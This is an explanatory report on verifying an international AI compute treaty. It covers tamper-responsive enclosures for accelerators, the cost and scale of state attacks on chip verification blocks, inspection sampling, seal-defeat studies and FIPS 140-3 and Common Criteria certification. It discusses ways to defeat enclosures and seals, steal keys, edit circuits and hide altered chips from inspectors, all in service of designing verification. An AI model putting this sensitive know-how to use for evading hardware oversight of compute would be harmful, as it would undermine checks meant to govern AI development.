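Evidence of tampering or an erased device key can deter an adversary that fears discovery, but only disabling the accelerator stops one that acts openly. Each of these responses can fail in a different way.

| Response | Adversary it suits | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving evidence | Covert | The host state repairs or replaces the enclosure before an inspection |
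| Erasing the device key | Covert | The attacker stops the erasing circuit, or copies the key first |
| Disabling the chip by overvoltage | Overt | The attacker drains or disconnects the stored charge |
| Disabling the chip with antifuses | Overt | The attacker cuts off the voltage that sets them |

Some visible seals have been easy to defeat, but a PUF makes a counterfeit enclosure much harder to produce. Even a copy that looks perfect would have different random variations and give the wrong key. The circuit that erases the key from memory may fail, and memory can briefly retain its contents after losing power. Immler and colleagues therefore say that the enclosure needs enough stored energy to finish erasing even if the attacker cuts the power.

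Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling an accelerator electrically, using large capacitors that charge while it runs. An alarm would release the charge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to ruin them. This method needs no change to the die, so engineers could add it to existing accelerators. Alternatively, a manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses across the die. The chip would work only if the right ones were set, and an alarm would set the wrong ones.

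Both methods need energy at the moment of the breach. An attacker who could unplug the accelerator and wait for the capacitors to discharge could open it safely. The enclosure would therefore need a battery, with the storage and shipping problems that Immler and colleagues tried to avoid. The antifuses would also be vulnerable if they shared one high-voltage source, as Petrie concedes for the licence counters in his scattered blocks. Nobody appears to have published a test of either method on an accelerator.

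A PUF could disable the accelerator without a battery if its key decrypted firmware that the chip needs to run. But Petrie and Aarne warn that the host state would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, reports a rough test of physically destroying the chip, with eight trials of small explosive charges on Nvidia's older P100 accelerator. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and in the other three the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The developer claims the approach is suitable for immediate deployment, but has not yet combined it with a sensor or certified a container that people can handle and ship safely.

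### Getting 1,200 watts through the wall

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the wall either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

A wall under the cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. Suppose, for illustration, that all 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimetres, roughly the area of the B200's two compute dies. If the wall were a polymer film 0.1 millimetres thick with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it would be:

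(1,200 ÷ 0.0016) × 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 375 °C

The accelerator would fail long before it got that hot. A film that conducts heat as well as silicon would add only about half a degree, but designers would have to build the sensing tracks into that film and keep them working under rapid temperature changes. An ordinary flexible circuit like the one Immler and colleagues used would not work.

A wall that surrounds the cooler needs openings. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that lets air through but gives a tool no straight path, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. A better-sealed version would keep one loop of coolant inside and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. The heat exchanger would have to be large, because the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack can give off about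 86 kilowatts, not counting the other chips. These cooling designs are proposals, and the 2021 radio test used an air-cooled server with only two ordinary processors.

### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Large AI systems break down often. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 accelerators involved 466 interruptions in 54 days, or more than eight a day. At that rate, the number of interruptions per accelerator per year would be:

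466 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.19

Some of the interruptions were planned, and staff can often restart a run without touching the hardware. If one interruption in ten required someone to open an enclosure, the size of the enclosure would make a large difference. The figures below are rough, because newer systems may be more or less reliable than Meta's.

| Enclosure around | Accelerators inside | Average time between openings | Main advantage | Main drawback |
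|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 52 years | A breach exposes only one accelerator | Must fit closely around each model of chip |
| An NVL72 tray | 4 | 13 years | More room for sensors and cooling | The links between trays remain outside |
| An NVL72 rack | 72 | 9 months | Fits a standard rack, so it is quicker to design | A breach exposes all 72 |

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that an enclosure stay sealed for good. Each opening gives the host state's technicians access to the hardware, and the other state would want to watch. A cover like the one Immler and colleagues designed would not survive removal. A radio system can take a new reference signal after a repair, but someone has to confirm that the technicians left nothing inside.

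Another option is to seal in spare accelerators and leave the failed ones in place. At the rate in the table, a rack would lose about seven accelerators in five years, so it would need roughly 10% extra. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. Spares might therefore be affordable under a treaty, but they would not help if a pump, switch or power supply failed. Petrie and Aarne also expect spares to work better in Nvidia's racks, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where a failed chip complicates routing.

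Smaller enclosures leave more wiring outside, where the host state could read or alter the data it carries. Encryption can protect those links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take only about 3% of the chip's computing power, even without dedicated encryption circuits. The link encryption that VentureBeat describes in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack could make it easier to enclose individual trays or chips.

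### Worked example: false alarms in a large data centre

Suppose a host state has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and that each enclosure gives one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. The number of false alarms a year would be:

100,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 100

If an alarm permanently disables the accelerator, the host would lose about 100 of its 100,000 accelerators a year to false alarms. If the enclosures used explosive charges, there would be about two accidental detonations a week. Larger enclosures with the same alarm rate would not reduce the average loss. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 accelerators, the roughly 1,400 racks would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, but each alarm would disable all 72 accelerators in the rack.

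A loss of 0.1% is small compared with ordinary breakdowns, but a failed attack may look like a false alarm, which is a harder problem. The yearly number of false alarms would typically vary by about 10 in either direction by chance, so the counterpart could not tell from that number whether the host had ruined a few accelerators while practising attacks. A response that pulverises the chip might also destroy the evidence. If an alarm only erased the device key, inspectors could examine the intact accelerator and register a new key.

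The example also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a power cut, a coolant leak or an earthquake could set off thousands of them at once. Staat and colleagues say their system would have to treat even a temporary loss of power as a possible attack, so its battery must work every time.

No published prototype has been tested nearly enough to show a false-alarm rate this low. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 device-years, engineers would need to see none in about 3,000 device-years, for example by running 3,000 enclosures for a year. The ten-day radio test on one server amounts to 0.027 device-years.

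### Could a state get through anyway?

Petrie and Aarne judged in April 2025 that states could likely defeat the best enclosures then available. They found it hard to estimate how much an attacker would spend to open each additional device. At $1,000 each, a state could open 10,000 accelerators for $10 million, plus the cost of developing the method. At $100,000 each, the same number would cost $1 billion.

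Their judgement is an inference, because nobody has publicly broken the enclosures they considered best, the four devices from IBM and Private Machines that then held the highest certification. But manufacturers disclose little about how these enclosures work, so outsiders have had few chances to look for flaws. Petrie and Aarne also think attackers have a greater advantage in physical security than in cryptography. An attacker who buys several enclosures can study the sensors and practise avoiding them, whereas a well-designed cipher can be secure even when everyone knows how it works.

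Researchers have publicly shown how to get around tamper protection in cheaper products. Staat and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson did this to two payment-card terminals with needle probes. A state could do the same kind of work with better tools, and some of what it knows may be secret. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, quotes Brian Gladman as saying that building systems that stay secure when someone misuses them or a part fails is the only area where "the closed world is still a long way ahead of the open world". Secret research could also help defenders, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced protection.

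Layered defenses would make tampering harder. Petrie and Aarne recommend putting a larger enclosure around a chip-sized one, which would make it difficult to bring an ion-beam machine or similar equipment close enough to use. They also suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't disable it by cutting a single wire. These measures should raise the cost of attacking each device, but no one has published a figure for how much.

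Newer work has not yet filled this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites a 2026 proposal by Happel for tamper-proof enclosures around accelerators. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, claims its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. No one appears to have published an independent attack on either design. In 2025, O'Gara, Immler and colleagues still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

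## How much tampering could a state do before inspectors noticed?

A host state that breaks one verification block gains little, because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators. How far it can go depends on what each further chip costs and on the chance that an inspector finds one. The cost has two parts:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

The state pays a fixed cost for work it does once, such as mapping the circuits, finding a weakness and ruining chips for practice. It also pays a cost per chip for the work it has to repeat on each one.

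### One-off work and repeated work

| Attack | Fixed cost | Cost of each further chip | What an inspector might find on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft by glitching | Months of research, cheap equipment | Under an hour of automated attempts, if the block were as weak as AMD's security processor | Perhaps traces of wiring on the board |
| Key theft with needles | About $200,000 in Tarnovsky's case | Six or seven hours in his case | An opened package |
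| Circuit editing | A map of the circuits, made from sacrificed chips | Hours to months on an ion-beam machine, plus the chips it ruins | Cut or added connections, under a microscope |
| Reusable fault in firmware or logic | Possibly years of searching | Almost nothing | Possibly nothing in the silicon |
| Production-wide trojan | A spy in the supply chain, or a cooperative manufacturer | Nothing | A difference from the published layout, if the images are good enough |

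Which attack is cheaper depends on how many chips a state tampers with, because some attacks cost more to develop and others cost more per chip. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ion-beam attack costs $1 million to develop and $5,000 per chip, while a reusable fault costs $50 million to find and $10 per chip to use. For ten chips, the ion beam would cost $1.05 million and the reusable fault about $50 million. The two would cost the same at about 9,800 chips. For 100,000 chips, the ion beam would cost $501 million and the reusable fault $51 million.

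The greatest threat to a treaty therefore comes from attacks with a high fixed cost and a negligible cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne want the block to be secure against non-invasive attacks, because those scale, but only resistant to invasive ones. Ansari likewise considers a supply-chain backdoor the more serious threat from a state.

The host state risks losing a reusable fault if the counterpart learns of it, because a single firmware update may fix it on every chip. But an update cannot repair a fault in permanent code or circuitry, and two of the methods that defeated Raspberry Pi's RP2350 could not be blocked on existing chips.

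### What one stolen key is worth

Each chip has its own device key, so the host has to repeat the theft on every chip, and the counterpart can cancel a stolen key without affecting the others. If a manufacturer gave a whole batch the same key, stealing it once would compromise every chip in the batch.

With one stolen key, the host can still run that accelerator however it likes while an ordinary computer signs reports that the accelerator is idle. In a fleet of 100,000, this frees only 0.001% of the chips. The host would also have to be careful about using the key for many accelerators, because two reports apparently from the same chip with different meter readings would expose the theft.

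The larger danger comes from messages between chips. If verification blocks add up a training run's computation among themselves, each relies on what the others sign. A computer with a stolen key could impersonate a block and understate its share of the computation, or receive data that the others encrypt for a genuine block. Designers can limit the damage by not letting any single chip authenticate others.

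Unique keys also offer little protection if each theft is quick. Stealing 5,000 keys would take about 39 hours at the rate worked out earlier for the glitch attack on AMD's security processor, though circuit editing would take much longer.

### Could a state alter 5,000 accelerators?

Ansari writes that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". He gives no time or cost per chip, and there appears to be no published measurement of either for a data-centre accelerator. The claim can still be tested by calculating how long each chip would have to take for it to be true.

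As an assumption, let each of 5,000 chips need 10 hours on an ion-beam machine, with 20 machines running day and night:

5,000 × 10 ÷ (20 × 24) ≈ 104 days

At the rental prices of $100 to $350 an hour mentioned earlier, the 50,000 hours of machine time would cost $5 million to $17.5 million. The next table varies the time per chip and the share of attempts that succeed. It counts each failed attempt as taking the full time and ruining the chip.

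| Machine time per chip | Every attempt succeeds | 90% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 days | 12 days | 21 days |
| 10 hours | 104 days | 116 days | 208 days |
| 100 hours | 1,042 days | 1,157 days | 2,083 days |
| Chips ruined | 0 | 556 | 5,000 |

Ruined chips could easily cost more than the machines. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, a 50% failure rate would destroy $150 million of hardware. The total cost would be higher, because these figures leave out staff and the work of removing each chip from its board, refitting it and testing it.

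A state could still afford this, so Ansari's claim fails if each edit takes 10 hours. If each edit takes 100 hours, the state would need 200 machines to finish in 104 days. Buying that many would be conspicuous but not impossible.

The claim looks much stronger against Petrie's scattered blocks. Disabling them could take about 5,000 hours per chip, so 20 machines would need more than 140 years to alter 5,000 accelerators. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the state would also need about 740,000 chips to end up with 5,000 working ones. The attack's plausibility therefore depends mainly on the block's design and much less on the state's budget.

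With 5,000 Nvidia H800 accelerators, a state could repeat the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in just over three weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million accelerator-hours. That cluster is now an old example, and a small one. Meta had already used 16,384 accelerators for its largest Llama 3 model, and by late 2026 Nvidia's tracking tool alone covered more than 100,000 GPUs. In a fleet of 100,000, 5,000 accelerators would be 5%.

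### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Inspectors can find out whether the host has altered 5% of its 100,000 accelerators by examining a random sample, because the host cannot know in advance which chips they will choose.

Let *f* be the share of chips the host has altered, *d* the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it, and *n* the number of chips examined.

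1. One randomly chosen chip exposes the cheating only if it is altered and the inspector recognises this. The chance of both is *fd*.
2. The chance that this chip exposes nothing is therefore 1 − *fd*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that all *n* expose nothing is (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
3. The chance that at least one exposes the cheating is everything that remains:

1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

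If 5% of the chips are altered and inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, 60 inspections give them a chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If they recognise only half the altered chips they examine, they need 119 inspections for the same chance. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance in other cases.

| Share of chips altered | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.1 |
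|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors need to examine about 3 ÷ (*fd*) chips, where *f* is the share of chips altered and *d* is the chance that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine it. The same number of altered chips is therefore harder to find in a larger fleet. If a state altered 5,000 chips, inspectors who recognized every altered chip they examined would need to check 59 chips in a fleet of 100,000, where 5% are altered, and 598 in a fleet of a million, where 0.5% are.

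The formula also gives the number of chips a cautious host could risk altering. Suppose the host has 100,000 accelerators, expects 60 inspections and will accept a 10% chance of discovery. It could alter about 175 chips if *d* is 1, about 350 if *d* is 0.5, and about 1,750 if *d* is 0.1. The last figure is not far below the size of DeepSeek's cluster, so weak inspections could let a state assemble a useful training cluster. Thorough inspections would leave it with too few chips for much beyond experiments or connecting other clusters.

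These results assume that the inspections are independent, which may not be true. If the host uses the same trick on every chip, inspectors who miss it once will probably miss it every time. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspectors' method can reveal the trick at all. The average *d* is then 0.5, but after 119 inspections the chance of discovery is only about 50%, not 95%. Examining more chips the same way would not raise that chance, but using a different method on some of them could.

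### Chips that never reach the inspector

Random sampling works only if inspectors could pick any chip that the host state has altered. The state has at least three ways to prevent that.

If a state keeps all its altered accelerators in an undeclared building, inspecting the declared ones will never reveal the tampering, because none of them has been altered. The other side would have to discover the building by other means, or notice that the number of chips manufactured does not match the number declared.

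A state can hide altered chips by swapping them out before inspectors arrive. If the inspectors announce their choice on Monday and arrive on Wednesday, technicians have two days to put an unaltered accelerator in the chosen slot. Asking the chip to sign a fresh random number would not prove which chip is in the slot, because a nearby computer with a copied key could produce the signature. Inspectors would do better to stop all movement of hardware, then choose the chips on site and check a physical feature that the host cannot copy.

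The easiest way to hide tampering may be to claim that altered chips have broken, since accelerators do break. If 5% of a fleet is altered and inspectors choose 60 chips, they will pick about three altered ones on average. The host then only has to say that those three failed last month and went to a recycler, rather than explain the loss of all 5,000 altered chips. To prevent this, the counterpart can require the host to report every failure before the chips are selected and to keep the broken ones. It should then treat any selected chip that the host cannot produce as a possible violation.

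A host could also divert chips gradually by overstating how many fail. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators fail each year and the host reports 2%, it gains 1,000 unmonitored chips a year, or 5,000 in five years. Inspectors could check a sample of the chips reported as failed to see whether they are genuine and how they failed. This would also make circuit editing harder to hide, because the host would have to account for the chips it ruined. Ansari lists inconsistencies in the chip registry, inspections and cross-sections of chips as ways to detect a state's tampering.

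### How often do inspectors miss tampering?

The hardest value to know is *d*. It could be high for an edited circuit if a laboratory compares the chip with its layout, though previous tests of that method used older, simpler chips. If a key is stolen through a side channel, *d* could be close to zero because the attack may leave no mark. Inspectors will usually begin by checking the seal on a rack or enclosure, which is quicker than a laboratory examination.

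The best public evidence on seals comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to keep them out. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could remove it and then reseal the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without inspectors noticing during their usual checks.

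Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, summarises the team's work on 244 seals, from simple mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones. The team defeated all of them, and never needed high-tech methods. These are the results for the fastest attack on each seal, by one practised person:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
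| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

An attacker spends little on preparing to defeat a seal and almost nothing on each repeat. More expensive seals were barely harder to defeat, with each extra dollar spent on a seal adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed.

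The team's other publications report similar results. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the researchers learned to spoof all 79 seals they examined, some of which organisations were using or considering for nuclear security and arms control. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covered 94 seals, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 more and demonstrated 289 attacks. These totals come from one continuing programme and probably overlap, so they don't independently confirm one another.

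The Los Alamos results do not show that *d* is zero for every seal. The team developed 393 successful attacks on the 244 seals, but proved only 7% (about 28) in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7% went through less formal tests. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing persuaded users that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement because it had no users to test. Seal users had reason to take the results seriously, but the team never tested most of the attacks against an inspector who was looking for them.

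Inspectors are more likely to detect attacks on seals if they look for them. Johnston estimates that 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, often just a change in how people install or inspect the seal, and that another 27% have feasible but harder ones. He recommends that inspectors learn the likely attacks and practise on seals that have already been defeated. According to Johnston and colleagues, users almost never made the simple changes that would have helped.

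Johnston also points out that an ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair or replace it. He proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which start with secret information and erase it when someone opens them. The attacker then has no evidence to hide and does not know what information to restore. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes. An enclosure that wipes its device key, or derives the key from its own structure, works on the same principle.

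None of these studies covers a modern accelerator enclosure, and the enclosures in the previous section should be far harder to breach than a seal that can be defeated in 43 seconds. But buyers also believed those seals were secure until someone attacked them. The parties to a treaty could measure *d* directly by having a team alter some chips or enclosures and mix them with untouched ones for inspectors to examine. If the inspectors recognised all 20 altered samples in such a test, the parties could be 95% confident that *d* was at least 86% for that attack, but they would need to run another test for any new attack.

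### Seals, cameras and records together

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, supplements its seals with surveillance and inspections. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data transmission. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications.

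The traditional IAEA seal, in use since the 1960s, is a metal cap with unique markings on the inside. Inspectors had to send it to headquarters to verify it. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with a new passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency has also used two kinds of seal together to improve reliability, and it seals its own cameras.

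Electronic seals also record events. One type sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and stores the time, date and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. Inspectors can read this record remotely and compare it with video. The seal's successor was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. The Los Alamos studies predate these newer seals, so they don't show how well the seals would resist an attack.

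For stored spent fuel, the IAEA can put a laser curtain around a whole area instead of sealing each cask. By the end of 2024, it had installed such systems at five facilities in four states. It has also authorised deep-learning software to review surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities, which greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on them. The agency reports that its surveillance, monitoring and electronic sealing systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, and says better random selection of inspections is key to its effectiveness.

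Layered safeguards help because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If a seal and a camera each reveal half of all intrusions, independently of each other, together they reveal 75%. With 5% of chips altered, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of discovery falls from 119 to 79. The benefit disappears if one action defeats both layers, such as cutting the power to the building. The counterpart would want separate batteries for the cameras and seals, and would want to treat any gap in the record as a reason to inspect.

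A data centre would be harder to monitor with seals and video than a store of spent fuel. Casks can stay in place for years, but technicians open racks to make repairs, and whoever reviews the video has to tell a repair from a swap. Sealing 100,000 accelerators individually would also take almost four times as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Sealing racks of 72 instead would take a manageable number, about 1,400, but each broken seal would put 72 accelerators in doubt.

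All these methods aim to preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of where the material is and what has happened to it. Inspectors can lose that account for reasons unrelated to the quality of a seal, as they did in Iran. The IAEA stopped verification there when military attacks began on 13 June 2025, and had decided to withdraw its inspectors by the end of the month (IAEA, 2026). In a confidential report of early 2026, described in JNS's *IAEA*, the agency said it could not provide information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of enriched uranium at the affected sites because Iran had denied inspectors access. Iran has since declined for now to discuss resuming inspections, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

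After a similar gap at a data centre, the old list of chips might be out of date. Before resuming random sampling, the counterpart would have to find out which accelerators were still there and count any missing ones as possibly altered.

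## What do FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certificates test?

Few buyers of security hardware can attack it themselves, so they rely on certificates based on laboratory tests. Two certification systems cover physical tampering. Under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, laboratories check that a product has the required protections. Common Criteria is an international standard whose evaluators attack the product and score how much effort the attack takes.

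### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs messages or does similar work. The maker declares a boundary around the module, and the certificate covers only what is inside it. The boundary can enclose a whole device, a single chip, or a security circuit that takes up only part of a chip, which NIST calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. A verification block on an accelerator's die would probably count as one. Since February 2026, one certificate can cover several such subsystems, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the official guidance.

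FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), lists the areas that laboratories examine, including physical security, software, key handling, self-tests and protection against side channels. A module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each area that has levels, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A module can therefore have Level 4 physical security and a lower overall level, so a buyer who cares about tampering has to look up the physical security level separately.

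US federal agencies must use modules validated under FIPS 140-3 to protect sensitive but unclassified information. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) says the government treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Companies therefore need a certificate to sell encryption to these agencies, whether or not they expect physical attacks on the product.

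### The four levels of physical security

The detailed requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The table is based on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). Each level adds to the protections of the one below.

| Level | Materials | Evidence of tampering | Response to tampering | Environmental protection | Fault protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None required | None required | None required | None required |
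| 2 | Opaque covering or enclosure | Tampering must leave signs | None required | None required | None required |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating that prevents direct probing | As Level 2 | The module reacts when someone opens a cover or door | A protective circuit or laboratory tests | None required |
| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion | As Level 2 | The module reacts when someone breaches the envelope | A protective circuit | Defences against fault injection |

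The environmental protection requirements cover extreme temperatures and voltages. At Level 3, the maker can either build in a circuit that shuts the module down or erases its secrets under extreme conditions, or have a laboratory show that those conditions do not compromise the module. At Level 4, the maker must build in the circuit.

The required reaction to a break-in is to erase secret keys and other unprotected secrets. No level requires a module to disable itself permanently, so even a Level 4 certificate is no evidence that a device could stop an accelerator from running after an attack.

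The requirements also depend on the module's form. FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, required a Level 4 module with several chips to have an envelope that detects intrusion. For a single-chip module, it required a hard coating that would probably ruin the chip if someone tried to peel or dissolve it. NIST says FIPS 140-3 made few major technical changes, so a Level 4 chip may not be wrapped in a mesh like the one on IBM's coprocessors.

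### From laboratory to certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates. They leave the testing to independent accredited laboratories. The process has four main steps:

1. The maker declares the module's boundary, chooses a target level for each area and documents how the module meets the requirements.
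2. The maker hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the documents and the module.
3. The laboratory works through the requirements one by one. For each, the test standard ISO/IEC 24759 sets out what the maker has to provide and what the tester has to do.
4. CMVP reviews the laboratory's report and resolves any questions with the laboratory. It then issues the certificate and adds the module to a public database.

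NIST calls FIPS 140-3 testing conformance testing. Two laboratories that follow the same steps should reach the same result. But a laboratory doesn't have to find the cheapest way to steal a key, and the certificate doesn't include an estimate of what an attack would cost.

For physical testing, the manual suggests mostly ordinary workshop tools, including craft knives, a magnifying glass, a rotary tool with drill bits, dental picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant. For electrical and environmental tests, it suggests a variable power supply, an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. Laboratories can choose other tools, but the list has no ion-beam machine, probe station or laser microscope, the main tools in the invasive attacks described earlier.

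An ordinary certificate lasts five years. To shorten its queue, CMVP also issues two-year interim certificates, for which it reviews the laboratory's work less closely. If a maker changes a certified product, the laboratory may have to retest only what the change affects. NIST added guidance in September 2025 on reusing evidence from earlier physical tests, and in November 2026 on environmental testing.

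### Side channels and the new edition

ISO/IEC 19790 covers side-channel attacks separately from physical security. It requires laboratories to test a module's defences against them at Levels 3 and 4, using methods from an annex. In March 2020, NIST replaced that annex with SP 800-140F, which approved no test methods. NIST published a draft revision in August 2021, and its *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page still listed it as a draft in November 2025. NIST's guidance log, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists no change.

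Certificates therefore usually mark this area as not applicable. A maker can describe its side-channel defences under "mitigation of other attacks" instead. A module can have Level 4 physical security even if no laboratory has measured whether its power use reveals the key.

In February 2025, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) replaced the 2012 edition of the international standard. The new edition's annex on side channels now includes ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for leakage tests. In a typical test, the laboratory records a module's power use while the module processes fixed data and again while it processes random data. A clear statistical difference between the recordings means the module leaks information.

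Passing such a test is useful evidence but does not prove a key is safe. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald (2019) examined the statistics behind the standard's 2016 version and reported "a number of grave issues". They also questioned whether leakage detection alone can establish that a device is secure.

FIPS 140-3 does not move to a new ISO edition automatically. The notice announcing it (Federal Register, 2019) specifies the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of the test standard, and NIST's standards page still specified those editions in November 2025. Moving to the new edition of ISO/IEC 19790 will take some interpretation. *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, by atsec, reports that Carolyn French led a session at that year's conference on cryptographic modules about "gray areas" in the new edition, which introduces concepts such as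 device attestation.

FIPS 140-2 certificates are no longer active. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all of them to a historical list. The move does not mean that anyone has found a flaw in the modules, and agencies can still buy and use them for existing systems.

### The Level 4 devices and the IBM attack

Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at the highest level in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines. The number may have changed since, because new certificates have come out and the last FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to leave the active list. NIST's public database lists each module's current status.

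Level 4 devices have protected some valuable secrets. Banks use IBM's coprocessors to process payments. For more than a decade, the organisation that manages the root of the internet's domain-name system kept its main signing key in Level 4 modules made by AEP. These are useful precedents for a device key, but in both cases the module's owner wanted to protect it.

Petrie and Aarne also noted that an older IBM coprocessor had been broken. That description fits the IBM 4758, which in 1998 became the first device to reach Level 4, under the original FIPS 140-1. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how to extract the keys that banks stored in it.

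Their attack exploited IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, the banking software that ran inside the 4758, and left the enclosure untouched. With about 20 minutes at the machine, an insider with one specific permission could make the software export its strong keys encrypted under a much weaker one. A circuit board costing about $1,000 could then find the weak key in a day or two by trying possible keys, and the weak key decrypted the strong ones. IBM changed the software in early 2002.

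The 4758's Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the basic software that started it and loaded applications, but not the banking software. The attack stole the keys through the banking software, so it is no evidence that anyone could get through the mesh. A verification block with a Level 4 enclosure could fail the same way if a flaw in its reporting software let the host state make a request that the block should refuse but doesn't.

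### How Common Criteria evaluators attack a product

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which customers will use it. A licensed laboratory then studies the design and attacks samples. A national body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the results and issues the certificate. The European Union has had its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria since February 2025.

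The best-known part of a Common Criteria certificate is its evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7, which mainly describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the design and the maker's development process. A separate rating, AVA_VAN (vulnerability analysis), describes the strength of the attacker the product must resist. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 cover an attacker with "basic" attack potential, AVA_VAN.3 covers "enhanced-basic", AVA_VAN.4 covers "moderate", and AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, covers "high". Two products with the same EAL can have different AVA_VAN ratings, so the EAL alone doesn't show how strong an attack the evaluators considered.

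European certification bodies and laboratories have agreed on tables for scoring attacks on smartcards and similar chips. The tables give separate points for the effort of developing an attack, called identification, and of repeating it on another device, called exploitation. This is close to the previous section's distinction between fixed cost and cost per chip.

| Factor | Range | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
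|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over a month | 0–5 | 0–8 |
| Expertise | A layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information to closely guarded design data | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 devices to more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of bespoke machine | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Open samples | Test devices that the attacker can program or whose secrets he knows | 0–6 | Not scored |

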